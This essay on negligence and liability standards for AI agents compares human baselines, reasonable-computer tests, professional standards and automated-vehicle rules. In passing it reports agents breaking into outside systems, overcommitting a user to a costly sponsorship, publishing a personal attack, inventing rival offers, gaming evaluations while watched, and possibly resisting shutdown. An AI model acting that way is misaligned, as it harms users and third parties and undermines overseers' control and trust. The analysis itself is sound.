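A quantilizer that samples separately for each firm makes more varied choices than a maximizer would. But its copies all use the same proxy score and imitation model, so an error in either affects every firm.

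Copying has an advantage too, because one update can correct every copy, while teaching 10,000 bookkeepers takes much longer. If the supplier tried the program in 100 firms first and found the mistake there, the loss would be at most $100,000. But a trial limits the loss only if someone notices the mistake early, and a tax error may stay hidden until an audit years later.

### Seeing more of the danger

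Suppose a delivery van crosses a hill 100 times in a winter, and the road is icy on two of those trips. Each icy crossing carries a 10% chance of a crash that does $50,000 of damage. A driver who can't tell which trips are icy faces an expected loss of $100 a trip. A detour costs $150, so under Hand's formula the driver may go over the hill every time.

Software connected to road sensors might be able to tell which two trips are icy. The expected loss on each is $5,000, so spending $300 on two detours would prevent $10,000 of expected damage. If the software sends the van over the hill anyway, it does no more harm than a careful driver would have done, either on average or in the worst case. But its owner has a much weaker excuse, and courts already expect people with special skills to use them.

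The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. If the software flagged 60 trips to catch the two icy ones, the detours would cost $9,000, still less than the damage they would prevent. If it flagged 70, always taking the hill, as the driver does, would be better. The owner would have a reason to prefer software that predicts less, unless courts asked what a careful firm would have installed.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological model in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

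People may already credit AI with more foresight than humans. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal. The system chose a harmful way to reach it and caused financial losses. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. They also rated the AI better able to foresee the outcome, with an average of 67.9 compared with 38.1 for the user. The experiment doesn't show that foresight caused the blame, because the AI was also closer to the loss and had broken a moral rule that the user had not.

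### Actions with no human record

A very capable purchasing agent might negotiate with 5,000 suppliers at once. No human buyer has ever done this, so nobody knows how a typical one would behave. Comparing each negotiation separately with human records could miss harm that comes from all of them together, for example if the agent pushed every maker of a part to sell below cost in the same week.

An imitation model is least reliable in new situations because, as Cohen and colleagues showed, it can't rule out acts that people would never commit. Greater capability makes this worse, because an agent that acts quickly in many places will meet more new situations and may be able to create them. One event Cohen and colleagues use as an illustration is sending an email to the White House, which an agent with an email account could do by itself.

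Novelty is less of a problem for the reasonable-person test than for human baselines, because the test doesn't depend on statistics. The jury in Menlove's case needed none about haystacks. A jury could ask whether the purchasing firm had first tested its agent on a few suppliers, or whether a careful person would have expected some suppliers to go bankrupt. But jurors have no experience of bargaining on that scale, so they may struggle to decide what the firm should have foreseen.

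### The case for the human level

People have long experience of one another's mistakes and have built audits, receipts and insurance policies to deal with them. An agent that makes half as many mistakes as a person could still do more damage if its mistakes are so strange that these safeguards miss them.

The human level also excludes many disasters without requiring people to be especially good. Cohen and colleagues note that a designer only needs to trust people to avoid the particular outcomes the designer is worried about. For example, a buyer who sometimes invents a rival offer will almost never sabotage a supplier's factory. A human baseline would have ruled out much of what went wrong in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organizations' computer systems without permission, since few employees would do that to finish a task.

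The human standard is also easier to check. A company can give its agent and its employees the same cases and compare their decisions. It has no comparable way to check whether a superhuman agent was as careful as it could have been. In the hill example, an inspector can count how often drivers take the detour, but has to rely on the software's own records to learn which trips looked icy.

Requiring AI to perform above the human level may also delay benefits. Suppose doctors misread 10% of 100,000 scans a year. A tool that misreads 8% is ready now, and one that misreads 2% will be ready in three years. Waiting for the better tool means 6,000 extra misread scans over those three years. But if selling the weaker tool delayed the better one by a year, hospitals would misread 6,000 extra scans in that year, cancelling the benefit. The case for accepting a modest improvement therefore depends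 partly on whether it delays a larger one.

Diamantis thinks that comparing AI with reasonable people sets the bar too low, since AI can and should outperform them at many tasks, but he also warns that rigid regulation and strict liability would hold back innovation. His test tries to avoid both problems by comparing an AI system's injury rate with the average for everyone doing the task, human or machine, so the standard gets stricter as machines improve and do more of the work. Suppose people cause 10 injuries per million tasks, the best AI systems cause 2, and an older system causes 6. When people do 90% of the work and the best systems do 10%, the average is 9.2 and the older system passes. When the best systems do 70%, the average falls to 4.4 and the older system fails.

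This test still measures only averages. The shared tax program would do as well on it as the 10,000 bookkeepers.

### What staying close to people gives up

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an agent close to a familiar policy limits the upside, because the agent must forgo the best policies available. Some of the lost benefit is safety. Suppose 5% of drivers take the detour around the hill out of habit, whatever the weather. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can take it on at most 10% of trips. Even with a perfect forecast and a score that counts crashes, the van would cross the ice nine times in ten, and the software would prevent at most $1,000 of the $10,000 expected loss.

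This problem doesn't arise in negligence law, where a departure from custom counts against someone only if the departure adds risk. A designer could copy the law and exempt clearly safer actions from the cap. But the cap is useful because people can apply it without knowing which actions are safe, and they would need to know that to apply the exemption. For example, a detour might seem safer because it avoids the ice, but it might also pass a school.

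The loss is smaller for tasks where people can check the result before using it. A program that searches for a mathematical proof can try steps no mathematician would take, because a separate program can verify the finished proof and a failed attempt harms nobody. When an agent negotiates, drives or runs a hospital ward, its actions often affect people before anyone can check them.

### Being as good as one's peers

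Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) suggests that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, and argues that this is somewhat bad but not terrible. Part of his evidence is an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest, where visitors were stealing petrified wood. When signs asked visitors not to take any, 1.7% took some, compared with 8% when signs said that many past visitors had. He points out that even then 92% took nothing, and that other researchers have questioned similar studies.

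One defense of mediocrity is that it is unfair to blame someone for refusing a sacrifice that most people also refuse. Schwitzgebel answers that some standards don't depend on what others do. An insurance adjuster who denies a valid health claim on flimsy grounds, betting that the patient won't sue, acts wrongly even if most adjusters would do the same, and is still to blame, though perhaps less.

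The fairness defense is weaker for an AI agent because extra care may take software only a few more seconds, while a human adjuster who checks every claim thoroughly may have to give up her evenings. The company bears the cost of the software's extra time and may complain that its rivals' human adjusters are no more careful, but this is the same defense and is weaker for the same reason.

Another excuse is that a person is already doing as well as possible. Schwitzgebel accepts this for some people, such as a homeless mother of three who has coped with a cold winter and physical abuse, but doubts that it applies to most. The excuse doesn't apply to an agent that could do better.

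This suggests that greater ability brings a duty to take more care in what one does. It is less clear that a more capable agent should also do more to stop harm that others cause. Software that reads millions of messages might be able to prevent many crimes by investigating suspicious messages and intervening, but few people would want it to do so without permission. A designer can therefore require a capable agent to avoid more harm in its own work without giving it more authority over other people.

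A standard based on peers can also drift once AI agents are among the peers. In the purchasing example, buyers invent rival offers in 5% of deals and an agent with q = 0.5 does so in 10%. If the agent handles half of the next year's deals and the company retrains it on all of that year's deals, the rate in the records is 7.5%, and the new agent invents offers in 15% of its deals. If the same thing happens again, the next version does so in 20%. No human buyer has become less honest, and each agent stays within twice the rate in the records it was trained on. The company can prevent this by keeping the agent's deals out of the baseline, unless the human buyers start to copy the agent.

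### A moral test against people

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral Turing test, in which judges would try to tell a machine from a person by talking with them about morality. A machine might fail this test because its answers were consistently better than a person's, which would let judges identify it. They therefore considered a comparative test. Judges would read pairs of descriptions of actual actions by a person and a machine, without knowing which was which, and say whether one was less moral. The machine would pass if judges did not rate it as the less moral of the two.

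In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 286 American adults read ten pairs of short explanations of why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. Each pair contained one explanation by the language model GPT-4 and one by a university student, which the researchers had picked as the best student answer. Before participants knew that a computer was involved, they rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict, possibly because its answers were better.

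The study tested explanations, not the actions that the comparative test was supposed to cover, and the two can differ. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60% of American ethics professors rated eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, almost the same as the 38% for all respondents.

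A test of real actions would be better evidence, but passing it would still show only that the machine's acts looked no worse than a person's. If judges gave an overall verdict, nine kind acts could outweigh one terrible one. They might also compare single acts and miss that the machine performs the same act a million times. A capable agent that could recognize the test might behave well only while it lasted. Philosophers still disagree about the value of such tests, and Bohn defends the idea in *The Moral Turing Test*.

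### Whether people hold machines to different norms

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway train carrying four miners. It will hit a wall and kill them unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four cases.

| Who participants judged | Switching the train is permissible | They should switch it |
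|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by company engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the man and the robot much alike, but were stricter when the description mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie point out that engineers have time, resources and foresight that a person at the switch lacks. The differences are modest, and some only just reach or miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stricter judgment would not reduce harm here, since refusing to switch the train leaves four people dead instead of one.

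Other experiments have given mixed results. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, found that in the same kind of dilemma people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. In eight experiments, *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that people judged a robot more favorably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. Chen and Xie also cite research in which people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit when sharing out scarce resources.

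In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine, and that blaming one party more meant blaming the other less. Studies of driving accidents have found that people blame automated drivers more than human drivers in some situations and less in others. These results don't support a single rule that machines must be a fixed number of times better than people, and most of them come from studies that used short invented stories.

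A stricter standard for AI would also have to apply to someone who can meet it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the law can't hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, they moved some of its share to the victim or the person using the system, neither of whom had built the system or chosen its safeguards.

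## Benchmarks set above the ordinary person

Negligence law expects more of some people than of the ordinary careful person. Several scholars and AI developers want to hold AI to a higher standard too, but they disagree about whom or what to compare it with.

### Special skill and professional standards

Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts counts a person's unusual skill or knowledge among the circumstances a jury should consider. If a decorator who is also a trained electrician drills through a live cable, a jury can find her careless for missing signs of wiring that she should have recognized, even though it might excuse another decorator. The rule works mostly in one direction, because ordinary poor judgment does not lower the standard, as the court held in Vaughan v. Menlove.

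The rule would be very demanding if applied to an AI system's own acts. A language model that plans renovations has learned something about wiring, plumbing, asbestos and building law, so a court might expect it to be competent in every trade at once. It would also be hard to determine what knowledge the model has, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still fail to use the same fact during another task. Exam results would therefore not show what knowledge a model can use on the job in the way that a certificate and past jobs would for the decorator.

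Courts hold professionals to the standard of a competent member of their profession. An ordinary person couldn't meet this standard, since most people can't read an X-ray, but it requires competence rather than excellence. Where courts defer to professional custom, as they long did with doctors, the standard can even protect a practice that a jury would otherwise find negligent.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi asks whether the people who build AI models should also be held to a professional standard. One difficulty is that AI modeling has no license and its methods change every year, whereas medicine has licenses, required training and a fairly settled idea of competent care. If courts based the standard on developers' current practices, the industry would largely set its own limit.

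Professionals who use AI remain responsible for their work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and who kept defending the citations after others questioned them. *Acting with AI* compares a lawyer in this position to a professional who relies on a consultant. The lawyer has to check the advice, but can do so properly only if the consultant is open about where the advice came from and how certain it is. The developer may share the blame if the software presented invented cases as though it had looked them up, but the lawyer bears most of the blame if the software labeled the cases as unverified and the lawyer ignored the warning.

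### Comparing an AI with everyone who does the task

Diamantis proposes a test that compares an AI system's injury rate with the average for all the people and machines engaged in the same type of conduct. A system can fail this test even if it is safer than people. Suppose people drive 500 million of the one billion miles driven in a year, and two AI systems drive the rest.

| Driver | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Crashes |
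|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| First AI system | 400 | 1.5 | 600 |
| Second AI system | 100 | 1.9 | 190 |
| All drivers | 1,000 | 1.79 | 1,790 |

The second system crashes less often than people do but more often than the combined rate of 1.79, so it is negligent.

Counting the second system in the average doesn't affect the verdict. The other drivers average 1.78, and a driver's crash rate is above the overall average exactly when it is above the average of the rest. But if one AI system did all the driving, its crash rate would equal the average however high it was, so it could never be negligent under the test.

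Diamantis argues that his test would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. Whether the second system makes people safer depends on what it replaces. It prevented 10 crashes if people would otherwise have driven its 100 million miles, but caused 40 extra if the first system would have driven them, and it fails the test in both cases.

In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis agreed that a firm whose car beat the baseline would owe nothing even if the car malfunctioned and killed someone. A firm whose car did worse would be liable for the accidents it caused. If each crash costs $50,000, the maker of the second system owes $9.5 million for its 190 crashes, but it would have owed nothing for 177. Chance alone often moves a yearly count of that size by about 13, so the maker could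 owe millions one year and nothing the next without changing its software.

A court also has to decide what counts as the same type of conduct. Suppose doctors read 90,000 easy scans and misread 2% of them, and read 5,000 hard scans and misread 10%. An AI tool reads another 5,000 hard scans and misreads 8%. The error rate across all 100,000 scans is 2.7%, so the tool looks negligent. The rate among hard scans alone is 9%, so the tool passes. Both sides would have an interest in which comparison the court chose.

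The test also requires a count of injuries. Police record car crashes, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns why, and a supplier who lowers his price may never know that the rival offer was invented. Diamantis himself lists discriminatory hiring, anti-competitive pricing and privacy violations among the harms that AI causes. Nobody has reliable figures for how often humans cause these harms, so for now the test works much better for driving than for purchasing.

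### Reasonable computers and reasonable algorithms

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott argues that the rules on defective products probably make suppliers strictly liable for harm their machines cause. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, he would hold the supplier liable only for negligence. Courts would then examine what the machine did rather than how its makers designed it, which Abbott (2020) considers simpler in *Reasonable Robots*.

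The present rules might hold back a safer technology. Suppose that over some distance a taxi firm's human drivers cause ten crashes that cost $100,000 each, six of them through carelessness. The firm pays $600,000 for those six. Over the same distance a machine causes seven crashes. Under strict liability its supplier pays for all seven, or $700,000, so the safer option costs more in damages. Under negligence the supplier pays only for the crashes that a reasonable driver would have avoided. If there were three of those, it would pay $300,000, half of what the taxi firm pays, but the people hurt in the other four crashes would get nothing from the supplier.

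A supplier would have difficulty proving that it had met Abbott's entry condition. Crash statistics cover all drivers, including those who text or drink, and nobody keeps separate figures for reasonable drivers. A machine that drives more safely than the average driver may still be less safe than a careful driver, which is why some rules for automated vehicles use a "careful and competent" driver as the benchmark.

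Once computers are safer than people, Abbott would reverse the comparison and judge people against computers. He writes that "we are all 'hasty and awkward'" next to the reasonable computer, borrowing a phrase Holmes used about clumsy people.

Suppose a driver takes a second and a half to brake and hits a pedestrian whom a computer would have avoided by braking in half a second. Under a standard set by the computer's performance, the driver is at fault, although no human could have done better. The defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* could at least have taken down his haystack. The rule would come close to strict liability for people who drive themselves and would push them to let a machine drive. That might save many lives, but it would weigh most heavily on drivers who can't afford an automated car.

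Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, notes that driverless cars and human drivers can cause similar accidents, and asks how a court could apply the same kind of test to both. She concludes that reasonableness generally works for algorithms that learn, and proposes a standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

Some of these differences are reasons to expect more care from a machine than from a person, and others are reasons to tolerate some of its mistakes. Courts make allowance for a person who has to react to a sudden emergency, but a moment too short for a driver to think may be ample time for a computer. But a few stickers on a road sign might mislead image-recognition software when no driver would be fooled. A court would find that mistake inexcusable if it compared the software only with people. If it allowed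 for how such software works, it would have to ask how well the makers had tested it on damaged signs, and it would then be judging the makers again.

### Requiring particular safeguards

A standard can also require certain features without any test of whether a particular act was careful. *Acting with AI* does this with its Reasonable Agent Standard, and one of its cases shows why. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

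Under the standard, an agent would have to describe its plan and get the user's approval before doing anything that is irreversible, expensive or legally significant, or that affects other people. When giving advice that someone might rely on, it would have to show its sources and how uncertain it is. During a long task, it would have to check periodically that it was still doing what the user had asked. Its developer or operator would have to keep tamper-proof records of instructions, approvals and actions, and a court could count missing records against whoever was responsible for keeping them.

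The proposal is in some ways stricter than what people expect of a human assistant, who doesn't have to write down every step. It is also easier to check than Diamantis's test, because an inspector can examine the code, the interface and the logs without needing crash statistics. Some coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already ask for permission before certain risky operations. The proposal would extend such checks to legal and financial commitments like the Davos sponsorship.

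A checkpoint may do little good, however. *Acting with AI* concedes that its standard needs testing and that users may habitually approve whatever the agent proposes. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and its user reads one request in ten, the checkpoint will stop about one harmful plan in ten, even though the developer has fully met the requirement. Asking less often might make the user more attentive, but the developer would have to know in advance which plans were dangerous.

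Users can also choose to let an agent act without asking them first. *Acting with AI* would let an informed choice to do so shift some blame to the user, but not excuse everything the agent does. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its proposed code was rejected. The operator had reportedly allowed the agent to blog and had not read the post. Under the standard, permission to send messages doesn't cover inventing damaging claims about someone, and a design that assumes it does is defective unless the system gave specific warnings or checked with the user again first.

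These checkpoints mostly protect the person giving the instructions. If the purchasing agent asks a manager to approve a message about an invented rival offer, a manager who wants a low price may approve it. The supplier, who has the most to lose, never sees the request.

### When a stricter duty discourages careful firms

Kolt finds a possible standard in the American law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under the Restatement of that law, an agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances, and any special skill or knowledge raises the standard. For AI, this suggests that an agent built for one field should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Kolt thinks the rule sounds reasonable at first, but warns that it might discourage the companies best able to build specialist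 agents safely.

Suppose a well-funded company can offer a tax agent that gets 1% of returns wrong or a general assistant that gets 3% wrong. If courts allowed specialists an error rate of 0.5% and general assistants 4%, the company would be liable for the tax agent but not for the general assistant, even though the tax agent is more accurate. It might therefore sell only the general assistant. Kolt fears that companies such as OpenAI and Google would respond this way and leave specialist agents to firms with fewer resources, whose products would be less reliable and less safe.

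Courts could reduce this risk by basing the standard on the task an agent performs instead of the agent's label. Any agent that prepares a tax return would then have to meet the standard for tax preparers. Negligence law already treats people similarly, since an unqualified person who takes on professional work generally has to show a qualified person's skill. But general assistants might then refuse all help with taxes, and some users would have nobody else to ask.

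Kolt also suggests placing liability on whoever had the information and control to prevent the harm and the money to pay for it. A large developer would then be covered whichever product it sold, so it would gain less by avoiding specialist agents. His warning is a prediction about how companies would behave, and it is strongest where the two standards differ widely.

### Telling an AI to act like a good professional

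Developers also set standards for conduct directly, in the documents they use to guide their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways Claude differs from such a person.

According to Anthropic, Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, remember earlier conversations or stop to consult a colleague. Many people try to trick it, and they can keep trying. It works at an enormous scale, and copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic concludes that Claude may need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high and, because it works so quickly, may need to take extra steps to let people check its work.

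Suppose a caller who says she is a nurse asks a pharmacist what dose of a drug would be dangerous. The pharmacist may recognize her voice or can call the hospital back, but a model usually has to decide from the message alone. If one such caller in 1,000 is lying, a pharmacist who answers 100 of these calls in a career has about a 90% chance of never helping a liar. A model that answers 100,000 such messages the same way will help about 100 liars. A good professional who knew that every answer would go to 100,000 people might answer more carefully, so a professional standard adjusted for the model's situation can be stricter than the pharmacist's.

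The adjustment can also make an AI do less than a good professional would. An accountant who discovers a serious fraud and is ignored by her superiors may be right to report it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic tells Claude to treat such unauthorized whistleblowing as basically ruled out for now, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports from an AI. Anthropic accepts that this can depart from what an exemplary professional would do. Claude's lack of information is also a reason for caution before accusing a stranger, as it is before answering one.

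In May 2024, OpenAI's first Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, likened the assistant to a talented, high-integrity employee. The boss is the user, or the developer when a company builds a product on the model. An employee is a somewhat different measure from a professional, because a doctor or an engineer has duties to a profession and to the public that an employer can't waive, whereas an employee's main duty is usually to the employer. The difference could matter for the purchasing agent, because the supplier's protection would depend on how heavily the agent weighs integrity against its boss's wish for a low price.

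Both comparisons also borrow a human standard that depends partly on punishment. A dishonest accountant can lose her license, her reputation or her freedom. Kolt points out that AI agents don't by default care about money or liberty, so these penalties may not deter them, and that making them care could be dangerous. An agent that valued money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. The developer, which does have something to lose, has to use training and supervision to do what licensing boards and courts do for people.

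### Testing models for reasonable behavior

Rane wants researchers to train and test models for reasonable behavior, and to examine how models fail as well as how often. A mistake that people can understand, work around and correct may be less serious than a rarer one that nobody would expect. A model with a lower error rate than a person could therefore fail this kind of test, though it would pass by Diamantis's measure.

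The cases Rane collects could suggest such tests. In a 1907 Missouri case, an employee named Embry had told his company's president that he would leave unless his contract was renewed. The president answered, "go ahead, you're all right", and told him not to worry. The president later said he had meant to come back to the matter, but the court held the company to the renewal because a reasonable person could have taken his words as a promise. A tester could put a customer-service model in a similar conversation and check whether it avoids reassurances that sound like commitments.

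In another case, a teenager sued Pepsi because a commercial seemed to offer a Harrier jet for reward points. The courts held that no reasonable person would have believed the offer. Rane suspected in 2024 that many of the best models might take the commercial literally. Newer models have probably been trained on text about the case, so a useful test would need an unfamiliar joke.

Rane also uses a Mississippi case in which a company had a worker clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable because a gasoline explosion was foreseeable, even if the burning rat was not. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that its models sometimes behave erratically can't excuse every new accident by saying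 that nobody predicted that particular one. This would partly answer the worry that negligence law can't cover AI harms because they are hard to foresee, but it leaves open how broadly a court should describe the danger.

Rane's proposal sets out a research program and reports no results from testing models. Rane acknowledges that what counts as reasonable varies with place and time. Software built in the United States to spot poachers in African wildlife parks might mistake a farmer protecting his livestock for a poacher, and a century or two ago many people would have called it unreasonable for a woman to practice law. Rane would exempt systems confined to tasks such as playing Go or predicting protein structures, because these systems are useful for finding solutions people would not.

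There is little evidence on whether models follow such written standards. Claude models invented competitors' quotes in the vending-machine simulations months after Anthropic had published its constitution, which may show that a specific goal, such as profit, can override a general standard when the two conflict. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behaved differently in the experiment with cheating teammates, but the companies also train their models differently, so the experiment can't show whether their written standards caused the gap.

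How specific an instruction is may matter more than how high a standard it sets. The cheating tests described earlier suggest that models follow an instruction more reliably when it says what to do in a particular conflict than when it is a general reminder, and "act as a highly ethical professional would" is closer to a general reminder. A company that wants its purchasing agent to meet that standard should probably also tell it never to claim an offer it does not have, even if that means a higher price.

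## The human-driver standard for automated vehicles

Lawmakers have developed the human baseline most fully for driving. Police record crashes, traffic law specifies much of what people should do on the road, and courts have long experience of judging drivers. British and United Nations rules now compare automated vehicles with a careful driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

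### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), Britain's transport secretary can authorize a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. To judge safety, the secretary has to consider a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. Automated vehicles could meet the first aim without meeting the second. If automated taxis crashed half as often per mile as the cars they replaced, but were so cheap that people traveled three times as far, crashes would rise by half.

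The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. In British criminal law, a driver who falls below it is careless, and one who falls far below it may be guilty of dangerous driving. This benchmark is close to the reasonable-person standard in negligence law.

The Department for Transport published a draft statement in June 2026, and its *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives the reasoning. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, had earlier suggested three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When the previous government proposed the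 competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

The department considers the standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of all miles and crash 8 times per million miles, while careful drivers cover the rest and crash 1.2 times per million. The average is then 1.88 crashes per million miles. An automated car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles crashes about 20% less often than the average driver but 25% more often than the careful ones.

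Under the draft, any data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This resembles the filter the purchasing company could apply to its records and has the same weakness, because somebody has to work out which drivers were paying attention, and crash records often don't show it.

The draft sets no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because Britain has too few automated vehicles for statistically significant results, some police forces have recorded collisions unreliably, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The department instead lists ten principles, most of them about behavior, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach,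 in which the benchmark would be a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The department assumes that vehicles that show these behaviors will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. The same kind of inference is reasonable for a person who passes a driving test, because people who handle ordinary roads well usually cope with slightly unusual ones. It is less reliable for software, which can drive well for thousands of miles and then fail at something a learner would manage.

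Under one principle, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, an increase that an average could hide. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne find some of the wording too weak, objecting that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists seems to require less than the careful and competent standard itself.

None of this is in effect yet. The consultation ran until September 9, 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects ministers to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before the secretary can authorize any vehicle. The self-driving taxis that Uber and the British company Wayve launched in London in September 2026 carry licensed safety drivers, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

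Once the system is running, the Act lets the secretary suspend or withdraw an authorization after a single traffic infraction, even if the vehicle's overall record is good.

### The driver in United Nations rules

An earlier United Nations rule, Regulation No. 157 from 2020, includes a numerical model of a competent and careful driver. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and the model applies to situations such as another car cutting in. Once the other car has moved more than 0.375 meters sideways, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, slowing the car at about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity.

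Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves in front of it. The gap closes by 6.4 meters before the model driver starts braking and by another 3.6 meters before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the initial gap is at least 10 meters, and the automated car has to do the same. If the gap is only 7 meters, the model driver would crash too, so the rule does not count the collision as preventable. A person who braked one second later than the model driver because they were looking at a phone would need about 15.5 meters.

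Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added an alternative driver model that begins braking gently as the risk builds. This model can avoid some crashes that the original can't, so the choice of model changes which crashes count as preventable under the rule.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved much broader rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives their central principle, that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces meeting reports in which a chairman of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch,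 and a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe). The careful-driver benchmark has therefore changed from a formula back to something like a legal standard, which somebody has to interpret for each vehicle.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association of American carmakers, supported the rules overall but objected to the comparison with a careful driver. It told the US regulator that the comparison defines no baseline and no way to show that a vehicle has reached it. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective so that manufacturers can certify their own cars. The association also objected to a rule that the system must not cause collisions, since no driver can always meet it. It would prefer measurable tests in specific scenarios. Those would be easier to apply, but a manufacturer could tune its software to the listed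 scenarios and do worse elsewhere.

The rules exist in two versions. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that apply the version under a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 gives those countries six months to object, and that version fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The United States, Canada and China voted for the other version, under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country decides how much of it to put into its own law.

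### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has built a more detailed model of a careful driver, called NIEON. The name describes a driver who is not impaired and has eyes on the conflict, meaning whatever is about to cause the crash. This driver never drives drunk, dozes or looks at a phone, which is a standard no real person meets all the time.

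The researchers reconstruct how each vehicle moved in a real crash, replace one driver with the model, and estimate when an attentive person would have reacted. They measure reaction time from the moment another car's movement begins to contradict the expectation that it will drive normally, and they allow more time if the evidence builds up slowly. Regulation No. 157 uses a fixed reaction time instead. A car that shoots out of a side street is an obvious danger almost at once, while one that drifts over the center line may look for a moment like ordinary sloppy driving.

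The model driver then brakes, swerves or does both, within the limits of what people manage in emergencies. The researchers simulate whether the vehicles still collide and how hard, and use the result to estimate the risk of serious injury. Finally, they rerun the crash with Waymo's software in the model driver's place.

A 2022 Waymo study compared a model of a human driver with Waymo's software in simulations of sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. The modeled driver avoided ten of the collisions and cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided twelve and cut the risk by 93%.

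Two crashes in a company's own simulator are weak evidence that the software beats an attentive person. The choice of cases also favors the software. A real driver had crashed in all sixteen situations, so the study could not reveal situations that people handle easily and software handles badly. The study does show that attention matters a lot, since the model driver had no special skill and still avoided most of the crashes.

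### Comparing crashes on real roads

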